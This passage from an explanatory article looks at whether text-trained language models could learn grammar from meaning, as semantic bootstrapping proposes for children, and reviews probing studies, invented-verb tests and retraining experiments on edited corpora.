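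The circularity matters less for Mahowald and colleagues' question, which was how much word order adds beyond the words themselves. It would invalidate a test of whether a text-only model's grammar corresponds to meaning, because the measure of meaning would come from the same kind of evidence as the grammar. Researchers also can't easily separate the grammatical part of a word's distribution from the semantic part. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) notes that semantic cues may overlap with cues about which words go together, since earlier computational work has found that a word's meaning is related to its distribution.

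Human judges are safer than text-trained tools, though they know grammar too. One way to keep grammar out of their judgements is to show them the words shuffled and without endings, as in the experiments with people. If a researcher must use a text-trained tool, it would help to check a sample of its labels by hand, especially for action nouns such as "kick" in "a hard kick". A tool that relied on grammar would label too many of these nouns as things rather than actions, making the measured correlation between meaning and grammar too high.

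*A Grounded Typology of Word Classes* (Haley, Goldwater and Ponti, 2024) estimates how much the words of an image caption depend on the image, roughly by measuring how much easier each word is to predict when the model has the picture. Across 30 languages, nouns depended on the image more than adjectives did, and adjectives more than verbs. This semantic measure uses images as well as text. It shows how visible a word's meaning is, but someone still has to label whether the word names a thing or an action.

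### Languages that mark agents differently

All these difficulties arise even in English, where agents and subjects line up rather neatly. English uses "he" for both the dancer in "he danced" and the kisser in "he kissed her", and "him" for the person kissed. Languages with an ergative pattern pose a harder problem. They use one form for the kisser and another for both the dancer and the person kissed, so the two agents are marked differently.

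About a quarter of the world's languages show the ergative pattern somewhere, but none follows it throughout, according to Coon's *Split Ergativity* (2019). Hindi is one of these split systems. *Ergative case-marking in Hindi child-caregiver speech* (2013) describes how the agent of a transitive verb (one with an object) typically takes a special marker when the verb is in its perfective form, which presents the event as completed, but not with other verb forms. The linguist Laura Siegel argued in 2000 that semantic bootstrapping can't explain how children learn case marking in such a language, because the agent isn't marked the same way in every sentence.

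A corpus count shows what the problem amounts to. Imagine 100 agents of transitive verbs in a simplified Hindi, of which 20 occur with perfective verbs and carry the marker, while 80 occur with other verbs and don't. Overall,

P(marker | agent) = 20%,

and the marker seems to have little to do with agents. Counted separately, the figure is 100% for perfective verbs and 0% for the rest. The correspondence is perfectly regular once the researcher knows to separate the two kinds of sentence. A child doesn't know this at the start, though one who can see that an event is over has a clue.

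In some languages the difficulty goes beyond case marking. In Dyirbal, an Aboriginal language of Australia, the participant affected by the action has many of the grammatical properties of a subject, so a rule linking agents to subjects would be wrong for much of the grammar. Pinker responded by making the linking rules probabilistic, so that they are one kind of evidence among several and what the child learns from the distribution of words can overrule them. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, replied that this change makes the rules unnecessary. If Hindi-speaking children must learn from the speech they hear which marking goes with which verb form, they could learn the whole system that way, and an inborn rule that holds in one part of the grammar misleads them in another.

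Adults seldom use the Hindi marker with children, because they often leave out the agent and rarely talk about completed events, but children learn the system with little difficulty. According to Narasimhan, they don't overextend the marker from kissers to dancers, as a child who started with one broad idea of an agent might, and the reason may be that their idea of an agent is narrower from the outset and never included dancers. Anyone making the count therefore has to decide first how finely to divide agents. A label that covers both dancers and kissers would make the Hindi correlation look worse than it may be for a child.

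### Finding categories without meaning

Ambridge and colleagues also doubted that there are universal grammatical categories for children to identify from meaning. Property words in Mandarin behave like adjectives in some respects and verbs in others. Linguists have disputed whether Samoan, or the Salish languages of North America, distinguish nouns from verbs. Ambridge and colleagues thought that noun, at least for names and concrete objects, was the only good candidate for a universal category. Pinker had accepted that categories vary and required only a family resemblance between, say, the verbs of one language and those of another.

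Grammar can vary between languages and still be related to meaning. Japanese has two classes of adjective, one noun-like and one verb-like, which Ambridge and colleagues cite as evidence that categories differ between languages. Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2025), in *Visual groundedness as an organizing principle for word class*, found that the noun-like adjectives depend more than the verb-like ones on what is visible in a picture, as nouns do. A researcher studying Japanese would need different columns in the table, but might still find that meaning predicts them.

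The stronger challenge is that learners may not need the correlation between meaning and grammar even where it exists. Many computer simulations, corpus studies and behavioural experiments support the idea that children can sort words by distributional information, according to *Lexical category acquisition is facilitated by uncertainty in distributional co-occurrences*. The psychologist Toben Mintz worked with "frequent frames", pairs of words that often occur with one word between them. In English, the gap in "you ___ it" nearly always contains a verb. Even a simpler context can be a good cue. In the speech that Feijoo and colleagues counted, 91% of the open-class words directly after "the" were nouns, but 46% of noun occurrences had no "the", "a", "my" or similar word directly in front of them.

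Words that belong to two categories cause trouble for this method. *Neural responses to category ambiguous words* explains that some versions start with many small groups of words and merge those that share members. Since "run" occurs both after "the" and after "they", it could cause a group of nouns to merge with a group of verbs. Some researchers have used such words to argue that distributional learning can't work, although text-only models evidently handle them.

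Distributional learning can also depend on the statistics of the text. *Collocational bootstrapping* proposes that learners work out which noun a verb agrees with partly from which nouns and verbs tend to occur together. In experiments with neural networks on artificial text, this strategy worked only when the exponent α in Zipf's law, which sets how steeply frequency falls from the most common items to the rarest, was about 1.4. The value in child-directed speech was 1.43. The paper cautions against reading much into the match, because artificial text differs from real speech in many ways.

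Sorting words into groups does not label the groups. Like Pinker, Mintz assumed that children are born with the category of noun, and he proposed that they attach it to whichever group contains the words for concrete objects. The label "verb" would then go to the next largest group, or to the group of words that take nouns as their subjects and objects. This proposal needs much less from the corpus than Pinker's, and it would still work on formal prose, where action words are nearly useless. *The Acquisition of Noun and Verb Categories by Bootstrapping* (Brusini, Seminck and colleagues, 2021) models a similar idea on a computer. Its learner begins with a few words already marked as naming an object or an action, called a semantic seed, and uses the contexts of those words to classify others.

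Ambridge and colleagues saw no need for the labels. If the groups already behave as nouns and verbs should, a child can use them directly, without a separate inborn category. The psychologist Martin Braine had reached a related conclusion. His *What sort of innate structure is needed to “bootstrap” into syntax?* (1992) removes every assumption about inborn grammar from Pinker's theory, leaving only the structure of thought as inborn. Grammatical categories then grow out of semantic ones by taking in new members that behave like the old ones, much as Macnamara had suggested. Braine argued that basic phrase structure was just as learnable this way, and that the theory also explains where nouns and verbs come from.

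These two positions have opposite consequences for a text-only model. If Ambridge and colleagues are right that learners can get most of grammar from distribution, the model loses little by having no inborn linking rules, and a strong correlation between meaning and grammar in its training text may play no part in how it learns grammar. Under Braine's theory, the model doesn't need inborn grammar either, but the learner depends even more on having meanings from the start, which a table of counts can't supply.

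## Testing whether a text-trained model has learned the link

Researchers can check whether a trained model has learned the link between meaning and grammar by looking for internal representations that track agents and subjects, or by introducing an invented word and seeing how the model uses it grammatically.

### Looking for agents and subjects inside a model

As a language model processes a sentence, it represents each word as a list of numbers and recalculates the list in a series of steps called layers. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per word. Researchers call these numbers activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a word from its activations. To make one for agents, a researcher

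1. collects sentences and labels each noun as an agent or not an agent;
2. runs the sentences through the finished model and saves each noun's activations at one layer;
3. trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged;
4. tests the probe on new sentences.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a score for each noun,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

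where the h's are the activations, and the w's and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. A positive score means "agent". The researcher then makes a second probe for subjects in the same way.

The usual mistake is to train both the subject probe and the agent probe on sentences like "the dog chased the cat". The subject is always the agent in these sentences, so the probes receive identical labels and learn the same classifier. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a single sentence pattern, "the … will … the …", and filled the gaps with 77 occupations and five verbs. Their linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the activations of recent models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. This pattern suited their question, which was about the mathematical form in which models store sentence structure.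 But the subject is always both the agent and the second word in this pattern, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show which of the three they detect.

The categories separate only in other kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | Noun | Subject? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat. | dog | yes | yes |
| The dog chased the cat. | cat | no | no |
| The cat was chased by the dog. | cat | yes | no |
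| The cat was chased by the dog. | dog | no | yes |
| The vase broke. | vase | yes | no |

A model passes if the subject probe matches the third column and the agent probe matches the fourth, even on kinds of sentences the probes weren't trained on. This guards against shortcuts, since a probe trained on passives might learn only that the noun after "by" is the agent, and would then fail on "it was the cat that the dog chased".

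If the two probes always agree, the model may have only one blended category, and it makes little sense to ask whether it expects two categories to match. If the probes sometimes disagree, the researcher can test how the categories are related, for example by checking whether the dog in the passive sentence gets a higher subject score than other nouns that aren't subjects.

### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

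A probe is itself a learner. With enough labelled examples it may work out the answers from whatever the activations reveal about each word, even if the model has no category of agent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels too. Since random labels follow no linguistic pattern, the probe can get them right only by memorizing words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

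selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

One test used 45 part-of-speech labels on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26 points. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good on the real labels alone, but the larger one could also memorize most of the random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of ways to study models' internal workings, still presents control tasks like this one as a baseline for probes.

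Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that such a score is due to the probe alone. Activations that record exactly which word is present also make random labels easier to predict.

Agents need a different control because the same noun can be an agent in one sentence and not in another. Giving each word one random label would make "dog" an agent everywhere or nowhere. A better control uses every noun equally often in each role, so that "the dog chased the cat" appears alongside "the cat chased the dog". A probe that had only memorized words would then be right half the time.

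Another control is to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models, of 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then gave each model a sentence with a question such as "Who took a walk?" and trained a small added component to mark the answer. The model's layers stayed frozen, though its initial word representations could still change. The models scored 36 to 45 on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap between the marked words and the correct ones. Copies whose layers still had their random starting values scored 24 to 26. Training on Wikipedia therefore added 12 to 19 points, and a researcher without the untrained copies would have attributed far more of the score to it. When Griffiths and Musolesi trained the whole model on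 the questions, the scores rose to between 45 and 66.

### What probes have found

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes to tell subjects from objects in Multilingual BERT, which is trained on text in many languages. For each of 24 languages, they used 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects of transitive verbs, leaving out passives. At layers 7 to 10, the probes were more than 90% accurate for most languages. Probes trained on one language and tested on another were right 82.61% of the time on average, so the model represents the distinction between subjects and objects in similar ways across languages.

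Papadimitriou and colleagues then tested the probes on the subjects of intransitive verbs, as in "the lawyer laughed". For most languages, the probes usually classed these nouns with transitive subjects. Probes trained on Basque, which is ergative, or on Hindi or Urdu, which are partly ergative, did so less often. Because the probes were trained only on transitive sentences, this difference must come from how the model represents nouns in those sentences. Even the Basque probes fell well short of a fully ergative pattern. The researchers attributed this to the dominance of non-ergative languages in the model's training text, and they described the results as somewhat noisy because they had so few ergative languages to test.

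The training labels did not favour "subject" over "agent", and the probes classed passive subjects, such as the lawyer in "the lawyer was chased by a cat", as something in between. Nouns for animate things were also 16 percentage points more likely to be classed as transitive subjects, after allowing for their actual role. In this model, then, a noun is more subject-like if it names something alive that acts. A learned link between agents and subjects would produce this pattern, but so would a single category that mixes the two.

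*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon on sentences in which role and grammar vary independently, using model versions trained only to predict words. Each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", had a passive version with the same meaning and another version that swapped the lawyer and the author. In all four models, the activations for the original sentence were closer to those for the swapped version than to those for the passive. People rated the passive as more similar to the original. So grammar influences how these models represent a whole sentence more than roles do, although the models might still represent roles less prominently.

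In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for that form. They wrote sentences about giving in 12 structures, from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". They trained a classifier on ten structures to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best result came from a layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they left out, which suggests that the classifier had learned features of particular structures.

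Attention heads, the parts of a model that set how much each word's representation draws on the other words, gave a much better result. One head in BERT gave 79% accuracy on the left-out structures, and in most structures it linked the verb more strongly to the giver than to the receiver, wherever they appeared in the sentence. This is good evidence that a text-only model can track agents separately from subjects, at least for verbs of giving. The evidence is limited to BERT because the analysis needed connections in both directions, and the other three models connect a word only to earlier words. Denning and colleagues also took each sentence's activations from a single point, usually the full stop, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues took them from the noun itself, which may be one reason the earlier probes did better.

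Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Griffiths and Musolesi identified neurons (single units inside the model) whose activity correlated with agents, disabled them, and then trained the model on the questions. Scores on questions about agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Each figure comes from a single run, though the same shift appeared when they repeated the test on other models. The larger models apparently did not rely on these neurons to identify agents.

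Subjects that don't act are another difficult case. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes models trained to turn sentences into logical formulas, so they are not text-only. They interpreted nearly all questions about subjects correctly. The remaining errors were in questions like "Who froze?" and "What rolled?", whose verbs had appeared mostly with an object in training. In those sentences the subject was always the agent, as in "a cat freezes the atmosphere". A learner that relied too heavily on the rule linking agents to subjects would make the same errors.

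### Teaching people an invented verb

Probes can find categories in a model, but they can't show that it infers a word's grammar from its meaning. Tests with invented words can show this, because the model has no earlier evidence of how those words behave grammatically. Many such tests leave meaning out, though. *Wug tests*, named after a made-up creature, check whether people can add the right ending to a new word, and *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) applies one to language models. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) presents models with a new verb in one sentence structure and tests it in another, so the models infer grammar from grammar rather than from meaning.

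Gropen, Pinker and colleagues (1991), in *Affectedness and direct objects*, tested the step from meaning to grammar by examining whether people would choose a new verb's direct object from the verb's meaning. The principle, which also underlies "pour" and "fill", is that the object names whatever the verb specifies as changing. Each of the three experiments had 48 children aged three to nine and 16 adults. An experimenter acted out an event and named it with a sentence such as "this is keating". The "-ing" shows that the word names an activity, but not what its direct object would be.

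In the first experiment, one verb meant moving a packet of marbles or pennies to a piece of cloth or plastic in a zigzag. The other meant putting the packet on an unsupported piece, making it sag. When asked to describe the action using the new verb, participants made the packet the direct object in 88% of their answers for the zigzag verb and 66% for the sagging verb. The difference was in the predicted direction, but participants still chose the packet more often for both verbs. Gropen and colleagues suspected that the sagging verb was badly designed, because the experimenter often had to nudge the packet into the cloth, which made the movement look like part of the verb's meaning.

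The second experiment used a cleaner change, in which a surface soaked in purple cabbage juice turned pink or green when the experimenter patted it with a sponge or cotton ball containing lemon juice or baking soda. For a verb describing this change, participants in every age group made the surface the direct object in most of their answers, and the four- and five-year-olds and the adults did so every time. For a verb that specified how the sponge moved, participants made the sponge the object in most answers. In the third experiment, the experimenter either put one piece into a container with several holes or filled all the holes. Participants made the pieces the direct object 81% of the time after seeing one hole filled and 62% after seeing them all filled, since a full container has changed more obviously than one with a single piece.

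The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the first experiment, 81% of answers for the sagging verb made the packet the object when the experimenter asked about the packet, compared with 52% when the experimenter asked about the cloth. Gropen and colleagues asked both questions about every verb, so they could separate the effect of the verb's meaning from the effect of the question's wording.

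All the participants already spoke English, so the experiments show that people use the link between meaning and grammar when they learn a new verb, but not that children first used it to discover what a direct object is. Similarly, testing a model after training can show that it uses the link, but not that it used the link to learn grammar.

### Writing the test for a model

A model can't watch the cloth change colour, so the test has to describe the event without giving away the answer. If the description says "Anna moves the sponge", the sponge is already a direct object, and the model could copy the pattern. Here is one item in two versions.

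Version 1, in which the cloth changes:

> A wet sponge travels to a damp cloth, which turns from white to pink. When Anna makes this happen, it is called mooping. It is still mooping if the sponge zigzags on the way, but not if the cloth stays white.

Version 2, in which the sponge moves in a particular way:

> A wet sponge travels to a damp cloth, zigzagging on the way. When Anna makes this happen, it is called mooping. It is still mooping if the cloth turns pink. It is not mooping if the sponge goes straight there.

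Each version mentions the sponge twice and the cloth twice, and neither is ever a direct object. The researcher then has the model calculate the probability of two possible next sentences:

- (a) Yesterday Anna mooped the cloth with the sponge.
- (b) Yesterday Anna mooped the sponge onto the cloth.

The model's preference for the cloth as direct object is

S = log P(a | description) − log P(b | description).

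The link predicts that S will be higher after version 1 than after version 2. If S is −1 after version 1 and −4 after version 2, the model gives (b) the higher probability both times, perhaps because "onto" is more natural with an unknown verb, but the change in meaning still shifts S by three units in the predicted direction. People responded similarly in Gropen and colleagues' first experiment, where they favoured the packet for both verbs. A single item is weak evidence, so a researcher would need dozens, with different events and invented verbs, and would reverse the last two sentences in half of them in case the model favours whichever noun came last.

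Comparing probabilities also avoids asking the model about grammar. Denning and colleagues point out that a model can fail a question like "who is the agent?" because it doesn't know the word "agent", or answer it correctly from memorized patterns.

The reverse test starts with the grammar. The researcher gives the model only "Yesterday Anna mooped the cloth with the sponge" and compares the probabilities of "The cloth looked different afterwards" and "The sponge had moved in an odd way". Children do well on a visual version. Fisher, Jin and Scott (2020) describe an experiment in *The Developmental Origins of Syntactic Bootstrapping* in which two-year-olds saw a duck making a bunny bend and the two animals each waving an arm. Those who heard "The duck is kradding the bunny!" looked longer at the first scene, relative to the second, than those who heard "The duck and the bunny are kradding!"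 Only the test that starts with meaning mirrors semantic bootstrapping, so a model might do well on the reverse test without being capable of semantic bootstrapping.

The same method can test nouns against verbs. The researcher would describe an object or an action, then compare "She saw two daxes" with "She daxed again". Introducing the word without revealing its category is hard, because "a dax" marks it as a noun and "to dax" marks it as a verb. "The word for this is 'dax'" is about as neutral as English allows.

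### What models do with invented words

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments close to this design on recent models. In one, four sentences established that an invented noun named either a container or its contents. For the container, Jim rinsed the glempkit under the tap and corked it. For the contents, he blended the tropmir with milk and squirted it from a bottle. The last sentence then used the container noun for the contents, as in "Then he sipped the glempkit", or the contents noun for the container, as in "Then he chipped the tropmir". English speakers readily make the first switch, as in "she drank the whole bottle", but seldom make the second. Two annotators judged the first kind of sentence more natural in 94% of their choices over 60 pairs.

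| | Chose the container used for its contents |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction training | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% |

The untuned Llama model is the most relevant here because it was trained only to predict text. It got 39 of the 60 pairs right (65%), against 30 expected from guessing. That is modest evidence that a text-only model can form a rough idea of what a new noun means from four sentences and use it to judge which verbs suit the noun. The GPT models also accept images, so they aren't strictly text-only. The noun is always the direct object, so this experiment tests which verbs go with a meaning more than which grammar goes with it.

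Bonial and colleagues' experiment with verbs is closer to Gropen and colleagues' question. Some context sentences gave an invented verb a meaning like "sell" ("The baker blesped a fresh loaf in exchange for two pound coins"), and others gave one a meaning like "transport" ("the forklift brulms the pallets"). The models then chose between "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document". English allows both patterns with verbs of giving and selling, but speakers avoid the second with verbs like "push" and "carry", where the subject moves along with the thing being moved. Children applied the same restriction to new verbs in a 1989 experiment by Gropen, Pinker and colleagues, but even the largest models that Bonial and colleagues tested did not. Bonial and colleagues' explanation is that text records the combinations people use but not the ones they avoid.

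A model that recognized "brulm" as a substitute for "transport" and copied its grammar should have passed, because English speakers don't say "transported her sister the document". The failure is evidence against the idea that these models infer a verb's grammar from its meaning as children do. But the experiment covered only one narrow class of English verbs, and its context sentences had already shown each verb with a direct object, so it provides little evidence about broader links such as agent to subject.

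Earlier models had a similar weakness. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) tested whether a model that has seen a new noun in one context can use it in a related one. The models could do this for pairs of contexts they had seen in training, such as the object of "spray" and the subject of "was sprayed". They failed when they needed the general rule that the object of any active verb can be the subject of its passive. Wilson and colleagues attributed the successes to the way the models place words with similar meanings close together. A new word can then be used in the same grammatical contexts as its neighbours, without a more abstract rule.

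### Text standing in for a scene

This kind of inheritance shows the limit of both methods. Gropen and colleagues' participants saw the cloth turn pink, whereas a model receives the words "turns from white to pink". Those words appeared many times in its training text, probably near verbs like "dye" and "stain", whose direct object is the thing that changes colour. The model could give "moop" the same grammar as those verbs and answer the item correctly without having anything that corresponds to the child's view of the event.

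Test items that describe events for which English has no ready verb can narrow this gap, but not close it. The spelling of invented verbs also matters, because models split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, and one of those pieces may come from a real verb. Using two invented words in each item, as *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) does, keeps a model from answering just by noticing which words tend to occur near the only unfamiliar one.

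Probes have a similar limit, because their labels come from people who understand the sentences or from grammatical annotations people have made. A successful agent probe shows that a human category can be recovered from what a model learned by predicting words, but it can't show that the model has a concept of acting that it could apply to an event nobody has described.

A researcher can replace the description with a picture. *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models* (2024) does this by having models match sentences containing new verbs to images, but those models also learned from images, so they aren't text-only.

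## Retraining models with cues removed from the text

Tests on a finished model can't show which cues it learned from, because the cues in ordinary sentences usually agree. In "the dog chased the ball", the dog comes before the verb and is also the kind of thing that chases. A model that treats "the dog" as the subject could have relied on either cue. Mahowald and colleagues found that people picked the subject about 89% of the time without word order to help them, so the two cues agree in most sentences of this type.

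The presence of a cue in the text doesn't show that a learner uses it. Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim make this point in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, where models learned an invented verb of giving from a single sentence. The things people give are usually inanimate, but whether the thing given in that sentence was animate had no reliable effect on the models.

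Retraining avoids both problems. A researcher removes one cue from a copy of the training text, then trains two models of the same design in the same way, one on the edited copy and one on the original. If the model trained on the edited text does worse on a test, the missing cue must have been helping. Psychologists can't run this experiment on children. Each model starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give slightly different results, and researchers repeat every run from several random starting points, called seeds.

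### Swapping words and shuffling them

Zhu and colleagues applied this method to child-directed speech from CHILDES. They made two altered versions of the text:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
| Word-swapped | you can eat your one when it's built |
| Shuffled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |

The word-swapped text keeps each sentence's main verb but replaces the other verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs with words of the same part of speech. Common words remain common and the sentence keeps its structure, but "eat" no longer occurs with words for food. In the shuffled text, "eat" still occurs with "supper", but the word order is random.

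They trained two kinds of model on each version of the text, with five random seeds each. The first was a small version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learns by filling in hidden words, and the second was the smallest version of GPT-2, which predicts the next word. All the test sentences came from the original text. RoBERTa had to guess the hidden verb in sentences like "Can you ___ me more?", and was correct only if its first choice was the actual verb, here "tell". GPT-2 had to give a real sentence a higher probability than a copy with a different verb of similar frequency, such as "play" for "want" in "if you don't want a new mother you better be good".

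Both kinds of model did best after training on the original text. Swapping the surrounding words lowered their scores on verbs, and shuffling lowered them further. To check whether shuffling did so simply because it destroys more information, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with nouns, swapping the words around each noun. For nouns, swapping lowered scores more than shuffling did. So the models depended more on word order for verbs and more on neighbouring words for nouns.

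Removing word order also reduced accuracy more on mental verbs than on physical verbs. GPT-2's accuracy fell by 9 points on six mental verbs, including "want", "know" and "think", and by 5 points on 13 physical verbs, such as "push" and "eat". RoBERTa's accuracy fell more on mental verbs too. In the experiments by Gillette and colleagues, sentence structure also helped people most with mental verbs.

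The researchers expected shuffling to do less harm to verbs if it kept each noun phrase intact, because the number of noun phrases around a verb is a clue to its meaning. Keeping noun phrases intact helped with nouns but made no difference to verbs.

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and pointed out how unequal the two edits are. Sentences to children average about four and a half words, and swapping replaced only 10.3% of the words in them. They also used adult conversation, written British English and Wikipedia. Swapping replaced 26.3% of the words in Wikipedia, but shuffling still lowered accuracy more there, as it did in all four kinds of text. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 13 points from 92.9% for child-directed speech, by about the same amount for adult conversation, and by one to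 three points more for the two written sources.

### What counts as a verb's meaning

These experiments test Gleitman's hypothesis by removing grammatical structure and measuring the effect on verb meanings. To test Pinker's hypothesis, researchers would have to remove meaning and measure the effect on grammar.

Both studies also count a model as knowing what "push" means if it can tell which sentences "push" belongs in, a definition of meaning that Pinker couldn't accept. Zhu and colleagues call this using distribution as a proxy for meaning. They defend it with the idea, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, that a word's contexts predict its meaning. They add that Gillette and colleagues also scored people on whether they could identify the word. But those people already knew the words, whereas the model's score shows only that it can tell which sentences the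 words belong in.

Padovani and colleagues also tested each model on sentences from kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Accuracy was high only when the training and test sentences came from the same kind of text. They took this as a sign that the test measures real knowledge of how verbs behave in a particular kind of text. But the result seems closer to familiarity with a style than to knowledge of meaning, since a parent who knows what "sit" means when talking to a toddler also knows what it means in a novel.

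The proxy may be acceptable for studying syntactic bootstrapping, which is how sentence structure narrows down the choice of verb. Using it to study semantic bootstrapping would be circular, because the meaning and the grammar would both come from word patterns. Labels from a text-trained tool would have the same problem.

The same caution applies to the order in which the models learned. After one pass through the child-directed speech, Padovani and colleagues' models chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but got subject-verb agreement right less than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This seems to fit Pinker's account, which requires meaning to come before grammar, but choosing a verb for a sentence already takes some grammar, and agreement is only one rule, which the models could have learned late for reasons specific to agreement.

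### Word pairings in place of a scene

Word patterns might still play part of the role that Pinker gave to perception. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Claire Hobbs and Thomas McCoy tested this on subject-verb agreement. A learner who sees "the dog in the park barks" could conclude that a verb agrees with its subject, or that it agrees with the nearest noun. Both nouns are singular, so both rules work, as they do in most ordinary sentences.

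The child in Pinker's account can see that the dog is barking and the park isn't. A learner that has only text can notice that "barks" often occurs with "dog" and seldom with "park", and infer that "dog" and "barks" belong together. After many such sentences, it can work out where the noun that goes with a verb usually appears, and apply that rule to words it has never seen together.

The strategy needs pairings that are predictable, but not too predictable. Hobbs and McCoy controlled this with Zipf's law, which they applied to how often each noun is the subject of a given verb:

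f(r) = K / r^α

Here r is the noun's rank, so r = 1 for the verb's most common subject, and K is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets how steeply the probabilities fall. In their artificial text each verb had 30 possible subjects, which gives roughly these shares:

| α | Most common subject | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 15% | 2% |
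| 3 | 83% | 10% | 0.1% |

For each training run, they generated 12,000 sentences such as "the singer by the dancer sings". The nouns in a sentence were either all singular or all plural, so no sentence revealed which agreement rule was right. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with about 1.6 million parameters. They did ten runs for each value of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and ten more with a text in which every verb had a single subject.

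The hardest test used sentences like "by the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", in which the subject differs in number from the other nouns and none of the nouns had occurred with that verb in training. When α was low, the models could handle new combinations of noun and verb but often made the verb agree with the wrong noun. When α was high, they chose the right noun for noun-verb pairs they had seen in training but failed on new pairs. When α was near 1.4, they were right almost every time.

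Hobbs and McCoy got the value of 1.43 for child-directed speech by fitting the formula to the 100 most common verbs in 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from CHILDES. The values for separate age groups ranged from 1.46 to 1.23, generally falling as children got older, so all of them are in or near the useful range. But the fit doesn't show that different verbs favour different subjects, as they do in the artificial text. If "you" is the most common subject of nearly every verb, its frequency doesn't indicate which noun a verb goes with.

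The artificial text had no meaning for the models to use. The pairings were arbitrary, and the models received each word as a single token, so they couldn't use the resemblance between "singer" and "sings". A statistical preference was enough to pick out the right noun in an ambiguous sentence, which is what the scene does for Pinker's child.

It did so only with intransitive verbs, like "sing", which each had one noun to pair with. In "the dog chews the bone", "bone" goes with "chews" at least as closely as "dog" does. From the pairings, a model can tell that all three words belong together, but not which noun is the subject. In Pinker's account, a child learns this by seeing who is acting. A model could learn it from text if words like "dog" and "girl" tend to be subjects whatever the verb, while words like "bone" tend to be objects. This pattern is how the correspondence between meaning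 and grammar appears in text, and a researcher can remove it.

### Experiments that come close

Apparently nobody has trained a model on text edited so that meaning no longer predicts grammar. The nearest precedent is *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024), which studied why some English verbs sound wrong in the passive. People accept "the cup was dropped by a boy" but not "one hour was lasted by the meeting". Pinker's explanation is that a verb can be passive if its object is affected by what the subject does, and an hour isn't affected by a meeting.

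Leong and Linzen took active sentences containing verbs such as "drop" from a corpus of 100 million words and replaced the verb with "last", "cost" or "resemble", as in "The pilot … lasted it into the water". The replacement verb then occurred with subjects that act and objects that change. They added no passives, and they deleted an equal number of active sentences that already contained the replacement verb so that its frequency stayed the same. They trained five models on each edited corpus and measured how much worse each verb scored in the passive than in the active.

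Replacing 30% of a verb's active sentences shrank this gap by 1.25 points on average, and replacing 70% shrank it by 2.53 points. For unedited verbs it shrank by less than 0.2. The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last", perhaps because "last" mostly occurs without an object, so even the larger edit reached only 9.1% of its uses. The kinds of things around a verb therefore affected its grammar, which is the direction of influence semantic bootstrapping requires. But the experiment changed one rule for three verbs, in models that learned the rest of English from ordinary sentences.

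Misra and Kim also varied the nouns and pronouns around a new verb, testing 756 combinations of features such as whether the receiver was animate, a pronoun, or already part of the conversation. Models that had seen the verb in one order ("gave him a ball" or "gave a ball to him") extended it to the other most readily when the features followed the usual pattern of English, such as an animate receiver and an inanimate gift. These changes affected a single sentence after training, so the models kept everything they had already learned about animate nouns.

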